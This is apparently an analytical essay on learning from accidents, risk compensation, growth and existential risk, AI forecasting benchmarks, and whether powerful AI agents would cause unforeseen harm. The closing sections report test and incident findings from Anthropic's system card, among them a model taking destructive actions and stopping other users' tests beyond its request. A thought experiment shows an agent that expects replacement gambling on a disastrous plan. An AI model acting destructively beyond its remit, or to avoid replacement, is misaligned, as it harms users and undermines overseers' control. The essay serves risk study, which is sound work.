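Suppose a fleet of aircraft acquires 11 new hidden faults a year, and engineers fix each one as soon as they find it. If they find faults only through crashes, each fault will cause one crash, and in the long run there will be 11 crashes a year. Now suppose each fault tends to cause ten near misses for every crash, and engineers fix it after the first event of either kind. Only one fault in 11 will cause a crash before engineers fix it, so there will be one crash a year. If crews report only half of the near misses, there will be almost two.

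Honest reporting therefore matters a great deal, but even aviation falls short of it. IATA found that governments had properly completed only 63% of the accident reports due for 2019–2023, and only 19% in Africa. There is much more secrecy about nuclear weapons than about aviation.

Learning also takes many similar trials. If every jet had a fault that appears once in 100,000 flights, it would appear about once a day in current traffic. The same fault in Concorde would have had only about a 40% chance of appearing during the fleet's whole career.

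Designs need to be fairly stable, because each change can add faults and make old lessons irrelevant. In the example, crashes would increase even with perfect reporting if engineers added more faults every year. But fairly stable designs can still improve. Airbus finds that the newest generation of jets, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, has about a third of the previous generation's fatal accident rate.

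Finally, the people who are supposed to learn from the errors must survive them. Airlines and regulators can investigate a crash and change the next aircraft, but after a nuclear war there might be nobody able to do the same.

| Technology | Similar trials | Survivable errors | Stable designs | Honest reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Tens of millions of flights a year | Yes, for the industry | Mostly | Good, with gaps |
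| Reactors | A few hundred reactors of many types | Usually | Partly | Incomplete public records |
| Nuclear weapons | Few real crises | Not if war begins | Partly | Often secret |
| New chemicals | Many products, but one atmosphere | Some harm is irreversible | No, new substances keep arriving | Some data confidential |

A long delay before harm appears can keep people from learning from their errors, even when the errors are survivable. If a technology causes a disease that develops as slowly as mesothelioma, millions of people could be exposed before the first clear sign of harm.

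Organisations can also lose what they have learned. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, apparently because workers had not refitted its bolts. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* treats this as more worrying than an obscure design flaw, because securing bolts is among the easiest parts of building a reliable aircraft. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025), investigators blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight, among other failures.

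Learning from failure, like any feedback, protects only against the harms people monitor. Crash investigations, for example, would not have revealed that even flights that land safely warm the climate.

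## Are gains in safety spent on greater risks?

When a technology becomes more reliable, people may use it more often or for more dangerous purposes. Expected harm depends on these choices as well as on how often the technology fails:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × severity

Expected harm is exposure (the number of times people take the risk) multiplied by the failure rate (the share of those times that something goes wrong) and by severity (the average harm when it does). Even if the failure rate falls tenfold, expected harm rises if the product of exposure and severity grows more than tenfold.

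Suppose a fishing fleet makes 1,000 trips each winter. Storms that nobody forecast catch one trip in 100 and kill an average of two people each time. Better forecasts then cut the rate to one trip in 1,000. The sea now seems safer, so the owners buy bigger boats and send them out more often, to fishing grounds too far for rescuers to reach.

| Fleet | Trips | Caught by a storm | Deaths each time | Expected deaths per winter |
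|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecasts | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 | 20 |
| Better forecasts, same fishing | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Better forecasts, more trips further out | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 25 |

The danger has moved from the coast to the open sea. Exposure rises fivefold and severity 2.5-fold, a combined 12.5-fold increase that outweighs a tenfold improvement in forecasting.

On American roads, an increase in driving has offset most of a large improvement in safety. Between 1966 and 2023 the death rate fell from about 5.5 to 1.3 per 100 million miles, but people drove 3.5 times as far, so annual deaths fell only from about 51,000 to 41,000. At the 1966 rate, the driving done in 2023 would have caused nearly 180,000 deaths. These figures do not establish the stronger claim that people take greater risks because they have become safer, since much of the extra driving came from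 a larger and richer population.

### Do people drive less carefully in safer cars?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that drivers take more risks when cars become safer. A driver wants to arrive quickly as well as safely. If a crash becomes less likely to kill, hurrying is less dangerous, so the driver hurries more. Economists call this risk compensation, or offsetting behaviour.

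Peltzman studied safety features that the American government made compulsory in the 1960s. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, they included seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. He used figures from before the rules to estimate how many people would have died without them, and found that actual deaths were no lower. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises Peltzman's conclusion that more deaths among people outside the cars, such as pedestrians, offset any gain for the people inside.

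National totals are weak evidence for this, because roads, drinking habits and the age of drivers were changing too. Other economists using similar data got different answers. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the benefits of the engineering appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found a sizeable partial offset but could not estimate it precisely.

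Alma Cohen and Liran Einav better isolated the effect of seat belts by comparing American states that passed seat-belt laws at different times in the 1980s and 1990s. Wearing belts reduced deaths among people in cars, and they found no significant increase in deaths among people outside them.

Evidence on brakes is less encouraging. In the 1980s, Aschenbrenner, Biehl and Wurm ran a trial with a Munich taxi company, which fitted some of its cars with anti-lock brakes that let a driver steer while braking hard. The company assigned most drivers to cars at random. Over three years the taxis had 747 accidents, and those with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference could have been due to chance. Observers rode along without knowing which brakes each car had. They reported that drivers with anti-lock brakes cornered more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately.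 When the company later made drivers pay part of the cost of repairs, accidents fell.

In *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed individual drivers in Washington State. Careful drivers were more likely to buy cars with airbags and anti-lock brakes, but neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. Racing drivers seem to respond as strongly to safety improvements. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

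| Study | Safety measure | Estimated offset |
|---|---|---|
| Peltzman | American car standards | Complete |
| Crandall and Graham | American car standards | Partial |
| Garbacz | American car standards | Little or none |
| Chirinko and Harper | American car standards | Partial |
| Cohen and Einav | Seat-belt laws | None detected |
| Munich taxi trial | Anti-lock brakes | Complete |
| Winston and colleagues | Airbags and anti-lock brakes | Complete |
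| Formula One study | Safer racing cars | Complete |

The offset was complete in four of these eight studies, partial in two, and small or absent in two. These counts are not a reliable guide to how often each result occurs, because several of the studies cover the same American rules. Winston and colleagues report that most earlier tests found some offset. However, "complete" offset often means only that researchers could not detect a benefit, and a trial with 747 accidents could easily miss a benefit of a few per cent. Some compensation is common, but there is no good evidence that it usually cancels the whole gain.

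The size of the offset may depend on whether people notice the change. Drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working, whereas they don't notice an energy-absorbing steering column until they crash. But the Formula One drivers responded most to changes that made crashes less deadly, perhaps because they knew their cars well and had seen colleagues die.

Perrow thought something similar had happened at sea. Captains with radar kept up their speed in fog, and in most of the collisions he examined, the ships would have passed safely if neither had changed course after noticing the other. In 1956 the liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* saw each other on radar, misjudged each other's course and collided off Massachusetts, killing 51 people. Perrow's case histories show how a crew can waste a safety gain, but they leave out the ships that radar kept apart, so they can't show whether radar made shipping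 more dangerous overall.

### Drift towards the edge

Organisations can lose a safety margin without anyone deciding to take more risk. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) described work as movement within three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and they lose control if it crosses the third, which may lead to an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures move the organisation towards the third boundary.

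Backup protections can hide movement toward an accident. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in 100. If two lapse because nobody has time to maintain them, the chance that nothing stops an accident rises from one in a million to one in 100, but the plant runs as it did before. Rasmussen therefore expected such protections to decay wherever pressure to save money was strong.

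His main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Different parts of the company had moved the ship to a port whose berths did not suit it, pressed crews to leave on time and allowed too many passengers aboard. Each decision saved time or money, but whether it was safe depended on decisions made elsewhere. Foresight failed because knowledge was divided among many people, and none of them could see how all the decisions fitted together.

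Rasmussen warned that widening the safety margin may not help, because people adapt until they have used it up. If the new design also leaves them less room to recover from a mistake, they may end up less safe than before. Safety campaigns counter this adaptation only while they continue. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it, since a margin they don't understand is likely to erode unpredictably.

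The model explains some disasters well, but Rasmussen drew it largely from accident investigations. Such investigations cover organisations that reached the boundary, so they can't show how many others drifted and then corrected themselves. The falling accident rates of commercial aviation suggest that organisations can resist the pressure for decades.

### Using every improvement to demand more

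David Woods, an American researcher on safety in complex systems, and his colleagues make a broader claim, the law of stretched systems, which holds that people use every improvement in a system to demand more from it, until it runs at full capacity again. They cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which armies used equipment meant to ease soldiers' work to demand more of them. Resilience Foundations' *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems* adds that adaptations keep a system working but can make it brittle later. For instance, a hospital that uses better scheduling to fill every bed treats more patients in a normal winter but has no spare beds in an epidemic. The AI company Anthropic has compared a capable model to a mountain guide who, being skilled, leads clients into more dangerous places.

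The law of stretched systems is too strong if taken as universal. Air traffic controllers used to keep aircraft above 29,000 feet at least 2,000 feet apart vertically. After altimeters became more accurate, aviation authorities halved the distance in most cases to make room for more flights. They used the gain to add capacity, as Woods would predict, but first calculated how much closer the aircraft could safely fly. Regulators can also preserve a gain by fixing the margin in law. An improvement increases expected harm only if the new demands add more risk than it removes, and we can't tell from the law of stretched systems how often they do.

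### Do richer societies buy more safety?

Economists have an argument for the opposite conclusion. As people grow richer, they value an extra dollar of spending less and their own lives more, so they give up more income for safety. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that societies do seem to invest more in safety as incomes rise.

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply this reasoning to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. (This is not the Aschenbrenner of the taxi trial.) They use the following formula:

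hazard rate = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per year. A is the level of technology, which sets how much a society could consume, and x is the share of that amount it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety. The other symbols are constants, and in the simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it makes possible, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep consumption where it was, x halves and so does the hazard rate.

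An imaginary planner chooses each year how much potential consumption to give up for safety, with the aim of maximising well-being. While society is poor, the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises. Later the planner gives up a growing share and the hazard falls. In a simulation that starts in 1949, with technology growing by 2% a year, the hazard is now about 0.1% a year and peaks around 2049, and humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe indefinitely from today. Consumption in the simulation grows by 0.8% a year in the long run, so the planner gives up more than half of all growth to make the hazard fall by 0.4% a year.

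In this model, faster growth is safer because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Jumping ahead ten years today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping growth would make an eventual catastrophe certain, since even a small constant hazard adds up without limit.

The result depends on several assumptions:

1. Society can always reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all its new wealth on safety (β is greater than α).
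2. Spending on safety has diminishing returns (β is greater than 1).
3. Each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the one before. Otherwise the hazard does not fall fast enough, and catastrophe is certain in the end.
4. A single planner sets policy for everyone and adjusts it as technology advances.
5. The danger comes from having risky technologies, more than from developing them.

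The paper's December 2025 version relaxes the last assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now say that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, adds that the safest growth rate has an upper limit if doing experiments faster makes them disproportionately more dangerous. The newsletter ignores that limit when it concludes that speed is the way to reduce risk.

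Slowing down can also be safer if people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that can delay development to do safety research. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed but 8% if the company does enough safety research first. These figures rest on forecasters' judgements, and Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive such research is.

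The assumption of a single planner is harder to defend. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes Carl Shulman's objection that an early draft treated policy as one global decision. Rival states do not escape an arms race by getting richer. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves describe a case in which safety policy improves on a fixed timetable instead of responding to technology. Faster growth can then make an avoidable catastrophe certain. Rasmussen observes that law changes more slowly than technology, which suggests that real governments are somewhere between this case and the ideal planner.

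Greater danger may also make people less willing to reduce it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people who expect extinction care less about the distant future, and so invest less in preventing extinction.

The planner also knows the hazard rate and how much each sacrifice would lower it. Wealth can buy protection against dangers that people know about, such as crashes and nuclear war. But even a much richer world in 1930 would not have paid to protect the ozone layer from CFCs, because nobody knew that CFCs would damage it.

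## Would a single artificial agent repeat civilization's pattern?

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model decides for everyone and knows how dangerous each technology is. No government has ever been in that position, but a powerful artificial agent might come closer. Anyone who expects the agent to run into the same surprises as people have needs an argument like this one:

1. As civilization became more powerful, its actions had more unforeseen consequences.
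2. Certain features of civilization caused this.
3. A powerful artificial agent would share those features.
4. So as the agent became more powerful, its actions would have more unforeseen consequences too.

The conclusion can't be more certain than the first premise, which is fairly plausible as a claim about the number of unforeseen consequences but much less certain as a claim about expected harm. So even if the analogy holds, it gives only weak grounds for expecting more harm as the agent's power grows.

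Civilization is also a single case, which makes it hard to tell what caused the pattern and therefore whether an artificial agent would repeat it. Suppose a man who smoked, worked with asbestos and lived beside a motorway dies of lung cancer. His brother, who smokes but has always worked in an office, can't judge his own risk from that death alone. Comparing technologies within civilization gives some evidence about causes. The contrast between airliners and CFCs, for example, suggests that quick feedback matters a great deal. But people ran all of these technologies, so comparing them can't show how much of the pattern was due to the people.

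### Which causes carry over?

Human brains have changed little since people first ploughed fields. Anders thought a gap opened between making and imagining because only people's ability to make things advanced. An artificial agent might avoid this gap, because the knowledge of chemistry that lets it design a new compound also helps it predict what the compound will do.

However, civilization's foresight was never fixed either. Satellites and computers improved weather forecasts without any change in forecasters' brains. An agent can also gain power from sources other than intelligence. If a company takes an AI system that schedules one warehouse and puts it in charge of every port in the country, the system immediately gains power without gaining foresight.

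Another possible cause is that civilization's decisions are split among many people, who know different things and don't bear all the consequences. Before the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, nobody could see how all the ferry company's decisions fitted together. A single agent running the ships, berths and timetable might have. An agent with lasting goals would also have reason to look for distant effects on those goals, while a company has little reason to look for damage it will never pay for.

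The agent has reason to study only the effects that matter to its goals. If those goals don't include the fish in a river, it has no more reason to study what it does to the fish than the factories upstream had. A single agent would also lose one advantage of having many separate decision-makers, which is that outsiders can notice harms. The warning about CFCs, for example, came from two chemists who had no part in making them. Even a thousand copies of the agent would probably share its blind spots.

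The world's complexity limits an artificial forecaster too, through chaos and the sheer number of possible combinations. A powerful agent would also keep changing the conditions it had learned from, as Jonas thought technology does. Speed could make this worse, because some harms take a fixed time to appear however intelligent the actor is. Suppose a product causes a disease that takes thirty years to develop. If use of the product doubles every ten years, it will grow eightfold before the first patients fall ill. If an agent doubles it every three years, it will grow about a thousandfold over the same thirty years.

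Competition pushed people to act before they understood what they were doing. An agent without rivals could wait. But if several companies each run an agent, an agent that stops to investigate may lose to the others. Even a lone agent may hurry if it expects that its developers might switch it off.

| Possible cause | One agent | Many competing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Minds stay the same while tools improve | Only when power comes from new tools or permissions | The same |
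| Decisions are scattered and others bear the cost | Mostly absent, except for effects outside the agent's goals | Present |
| The world is complex and keeps changing | Present | Present, and harder to predict |
| Competition forces haste | Present only while the agent is insecure | Present |

So the transfer argument is much stronger for a world of many agents, which would resemble civilization in most of these respects. For a single agent, a lot depends on whether its foresight grows with its power, which researchers can already partly measure.

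### AI forecasters against the best humans

ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

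The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters were ahead of AI by 0.017 points and projected that AI would catch up around November 2026. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

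The comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the Institute uses statistics to compare them with systems that answer different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares steadily improving AI with a fixed human baseline. On the market questions, forecasters receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test did worse than that price and none clearly beat it. A system could therefore rank highly just by staying close to the price.

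The forecasting website Metaculus runs live contests between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero is a draw:

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
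| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots' probability was about 82% of the professionals', and a score of −0.26 means it was 99.7%. The summer difference is far too small to tell from chance, though four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

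Some forecasters have changed their minds as a result. A year before publishing *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, and he reports that a bot was leading a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, on 20 August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the live results support his view.

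These contests test only part of the foresight an agent would need. The *FutureEval spring results* covered events due within about five months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Forecasters could not affect these events, whereas an agent has to predict the effects of its own actions.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes two harder kinds of forecast that come closer to this. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary questions, and the experts Alexander consulted thought the systems still trailed the top superforecasters. A causal forecast is an estimate of the difference the first event makes to the second. If a city hires more police, for example, crime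 may well be higher the next year even if the extra police reduce it, because cities tend to hire police when crime is already rising. An agent that confused the two could draw the wrong conclusion about the effects of its own actions even if its conditional forecasts were perfect.

Alexander also reports that human and AI forecasters underestimate progress in AI every year. He counts as one failure a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. A single miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But consistent underestimates are a bad sign, especially for an agent that has to predict what more capable versions of itself will do.

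It is unclear how much further AI forecasting can improve. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think chance already accounts for most of the remaining error. If they are right, this kind of foresight will level off near where it is now while technological power keeps growing. Alexander expects the answer to be clear within about two years.

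### Why task horizons can't settle it

The best-known measure of growing AI ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's task horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the system succeeds half the time. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

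*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) extended the tests to much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish work that takes a person about a week, and the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

The best AI score on ForecastBench improved by about 13% between October 2024 and October 2025, from 0.117 to 0.102. A reader who compared this with the tenfold figure might conclude that power is growing much faster than foresight.

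This would be a mistake, because task horizons have no upper limit, while a Brier score cannot fall below the uncertainty in the events themselves. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster, who says 10%, will average 0.09. One who says 20%, twice the true chance, will average 0.10, so a serious error adds only 0.01 to the score. An improvement of 13% could be most of what was possible or very little of it, depending on how predictable the questions were.

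Equal steps on METR's time-horizon scale are not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different assumptions about how long people take hardly change the horizon's doubling time, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

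Task horizons are also a rough measure of power. METR's earlier tasks were mostly self-contained software problems that a computer could grade. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A system that can finish a week's programming also has little power in the sense relevant here until somebody connects it to something it can affect.

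METR's newer tests include tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new test of AI ability. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. AI has improved fastest at work such as coding and mathematics, where developers can check the results automatically and train on them. This suggests that foresight could lag even in an agent whose mind is not fixed, because long-range predictions take too long to check. Developers can train a forecaster on last month's elections, but they cannot wait twenty years to learn whether it correctly predicted a chemical's side effects.

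A fair test would give an agent increasing power, ask it at each level to predict the effects of its actions, and count the harms it failed to predict. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. The same method could show whether unpredicted harms increase with an agent's power in the game. However, the game's rules are fixed, so nobody can discover a new kind of harm in it.

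### Does learning require failure?

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a LessWrong post from January 2025, argues that an agent will keep making mistakes however intelligent it becomes, because there is always a harder problem at the edge of its abilities. Its author distinguishes factual knowledge from know-how, and thinks only know-how counts when judging whether an agent is intelligent. People get know-how by trying, failing and adjusting. Books can spare them many of the failures, but most of the knowledge in them came from earlier people's attempts. An agent that tries something radically new has no such knowledge to draw on. The author fears that a superintelligence might kill everyone by accident while experimenting with advanced physics.

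One reader replied that existing knowledge implies far more know-how than people have worked out from it. A superintelligence might work out how to do thousands of things people have never attempted, much as engineers calculated satellite orbits in advance. Another reader thought mistakes would almost disappear at extreme levels of intelligence. On this view, a superintelligence would simulate the world by predicting molecules from atoms, cells from molecules, and so on up to whole societies. Since all atoms of one kind follow the same rules, it would need surprisingly little data to learn them accurately.

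Simulation would help, but a simulation leaves out whatever its designers wrongly think they can ignore. That is how the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb misjudged its yield, and why models of the ozone layer failed to predict the Antarctic hole. Unless a superintelligence had unlimited computing power, it would also have to simplify its simulations, and it could leave out something that mattered.

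The post is more convincing about mistakes in general than about disasters. A mistake at the limit of someone's ability can be harmless if it happens on paper. As another reader pointed out, Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, and this did not weaken humanity's position relative to chimpanzees. An agent will attempt the hardest problem it can find only if its goals or its users require it, though the history of stretched systems suggests that users often will. An agent could also keep making mistakes while the harm they cause stays constant or falls, so the argument needs a further reason why the mistakes would get worse.

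Failure may also matter less to an agent than to everyone else. The reader who stressed hidden know-how imagined an agent trying a hundred plans at once and needing only one to work. If each plan has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 95%, though on average 97 fail. An agent that can withstand those failures is very powerful without being good at predicting which plans will work, and any of the failed plans might harm bystanders.

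### Would a capable agent know its limits?

An agent doesn't need to foresee every consequence if it knows which actions have consequences it can't foresee. It could run small trials, avoid steps it couldn't reverse, and refuse plans whose worst result it couldn't judge. It would have selfish reasons for this, since a catastrophe might destroy the power stations and chip factories it depends on. The LessWrong post accepts part of this argument. If an agent learns that some actions now open to it could destroy it in ways people don't understand, it may become reluctant to do what people ask.

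Avoiding overconfidence matters most, because an agent that is wrongly sure an action is safe will go ahead with it, when doubt could have led it to hold back. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) includes confidently wrong predictions of harm among the things people cannot accept from a superintelligent AI.

The forecasting contests give some reason for optimism, because they reward forecasters for stating their uncertainty honestly as well as for being right. An agent can also estimate how often new kinds of action have gone wrong and allow for that, even if it can't predict what will go wrong this time. But a good record of forecasting elections and car sales does not show that an agent can judge how confident to be about dangers unlike any it has met. Self-interest is not enough to prevent harm either, since the people who made CFCs damaged an ozone layer that they also depended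 on.

An agent can also get better at finding plans faster than it gets better at judging them. Suppose one plan in 100 would be disastrous, and the agent recognises 99% of the disastrous ones. If it considers 100 plans, there is about a 1% chance that a disastrous plan will pass its checks. If it considers 10,000, the chance is 63%. The plan that passes may look better than all the others, because drastic plans appear to offer more and the agent has overlooked the harm. Decision analysts call a version of this the optimiser's curse. An agent that knows about the effect can correct for it by distrusting plans that look unusually good, but it then loses some of the benefit of searching widely.

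Self-interest can favour a gamble. Suppose an agent expects its developers to replace it next month. It estimates that it has a 5% chance of achieving its goal if it does nothing. It also has a plan that it thinks has a 20% chance of achieving the goal and an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If it cares only about its goal, it will try the plan. If disaster follows, the agent didn't fail to foresee it, since it had considered it the likely outcome.

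### Accidents and indifference

A misaligned agent can do harm that it fails to foresee, or harm that it foresees and does not mind. Suppose an agent runs a salmon farm with the sole goal of producing as much salmon as possible. It tries a new feed, which unexpectedly poisons the salmon. That is an accident from the agent's point of view, and with a better forecast it would have chosen another feed.

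Suppose instead that the feed works, and the agent correctly predicts that it will kill all the mussels along the coast. Mussels are not part of the agent's goal, so the agent goes ahead. It has made no mistake, though the developers never intended this and may call it an accident. Better foresight would not have saved the mussels. The developers would have had to give the agent different goals, or less control over what went into the water.

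The agent might also kill the mussels without foreseeing it, because it had no reason to check. Even a perfect forecast would not have changed the outcome. Developers could require the agent to look for such effects and report them, but this helps only if somebody else reads the report and has the authority to stop the feed.

Some people doubt that a very capable agent would do harm its developers obviously didn't want. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* discusses a thought experiment in which developers tell a superintelligence to make people happy, and it rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. The article argues that it is contradictory for the system to be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and yet hold such an absurd view of benevolence.

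*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replies on behalf of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the view that superintelligence could be catastrophic. In his argument, the agent could learn from people's protests that they hate the plan and still carry on, because its goal is happiness and not consent. The argument does not assume that the agent ignores the protests or is certain it is right. The reply is correct on this point, since knowing what people want is different from wanting it. The original objection would succeed only if the developers had made the agent aim at what they meant.

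Better foresight therefore reduces the harm an agent does by mistake, but may increase the harm it does to things its goals leave out. A salmon-farming agent that predicts well will poison fewer salmon, but it will also find more ways to raise output at the expense of everything else on the coast. If AI's foresight keeps pace with its power, that is reassuring only for agents whose goals include what people care about.

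A misaligned agent could still have a very large accident by its own standards if it built a more capable successor whose goals differed from its own. The reader who expected simulation to prevent almost all mistakes made an exception for this case, because fully simulating a smarter mind amounts to building it. That reader thought a wise agent would take its time, since the universe might last a trillion years and finishing a thousand years sooner would gain almost nothing. An agent with rivals might not be able to wait that long.

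## What have accidents with AI agents shown so far?

No AI agent yet has the power of those in these thought experiments, but agents already do real work, and the companies that build them have begun to publish accounts of what goes wrong. The fullest accounts come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, but wrote that it probably also posed the greatest risk from misalignment.

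Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and those guides can reach more dangerous places. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it acts on a bad intention or misunderstands a request. It often chooses methods that ordinary users find hard to follow, so its mistakes are harder to spot. And because it usually works well, people give it more freedom and check on it less.

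Greater capability raises exposure and severity in the formula for expected harm, while better alignment lowers the failure rate, so risk rises only if the first effect is larger than the second.

### How much worse must each failure be?

Anthropic built a test of destructive behaviour for the card. The model is partway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects, with little time and nobody available to answer questions. Another AI model simulates the results of its commands, so no real damage occurs. The model fails if it acts destructively or if it stops without looking properly for a safe solution. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time and stopped too easily another 0.5% of the time.

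*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, gives the combined failure rates for two earlier models. Dividing each rate by Mythos Preview's rate shows how many times worse Mythos Preview's average failure would have to be to cancel the improvement.

| Model | Failure rate | Break-even increase in harm per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% | 31 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 10 times |
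| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% | – |

These figures assume that people give each model the same number of tasks. If they gave Mythos Preview three times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, its failures would have to be only about 3.4 times as bad to break even. The rates also include failures in which a model merely gave up. Even if all of Opus 4.6's failures had been destructive, the break-even figure for destructive actions alone would be about 27.

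A more realistic test gives a much lower figure. Anthropic took records of coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut each one off just before that point, and let Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview choose the next step. Opus 4.6 chose a destructive step in 40–48% of cases and Mythos Preview in 18–25%, so Mythos Preview's failures would need to be only about twice as bad to offset its lower failure rate. However, the test starts from situations already known to be dangerous, so it doesn't measure how often they arise.

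A tenfold increase in harm is more plausible in some kinds of work than in others. A model that deletes the wrong file does about the same damage however capable it is. Capability matters far more in cybersecurity. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably.

Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents when its own staff used the model, nearly all of them with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test that was no longer useful, and it stopped similar tests belonging to all other users, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic attributed the increase in incidents mainly to wider use of the model and only partly to slightly worse behaviour in the early versions. This supports the comparison with the guide, at least for the number of incidents.

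Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". That rating leaves out "honest mistakes", so it excludes the accidents that matter most to the thesis, in which an agent with good goals fails to foresee a result.

### Attacks on real systems during tests

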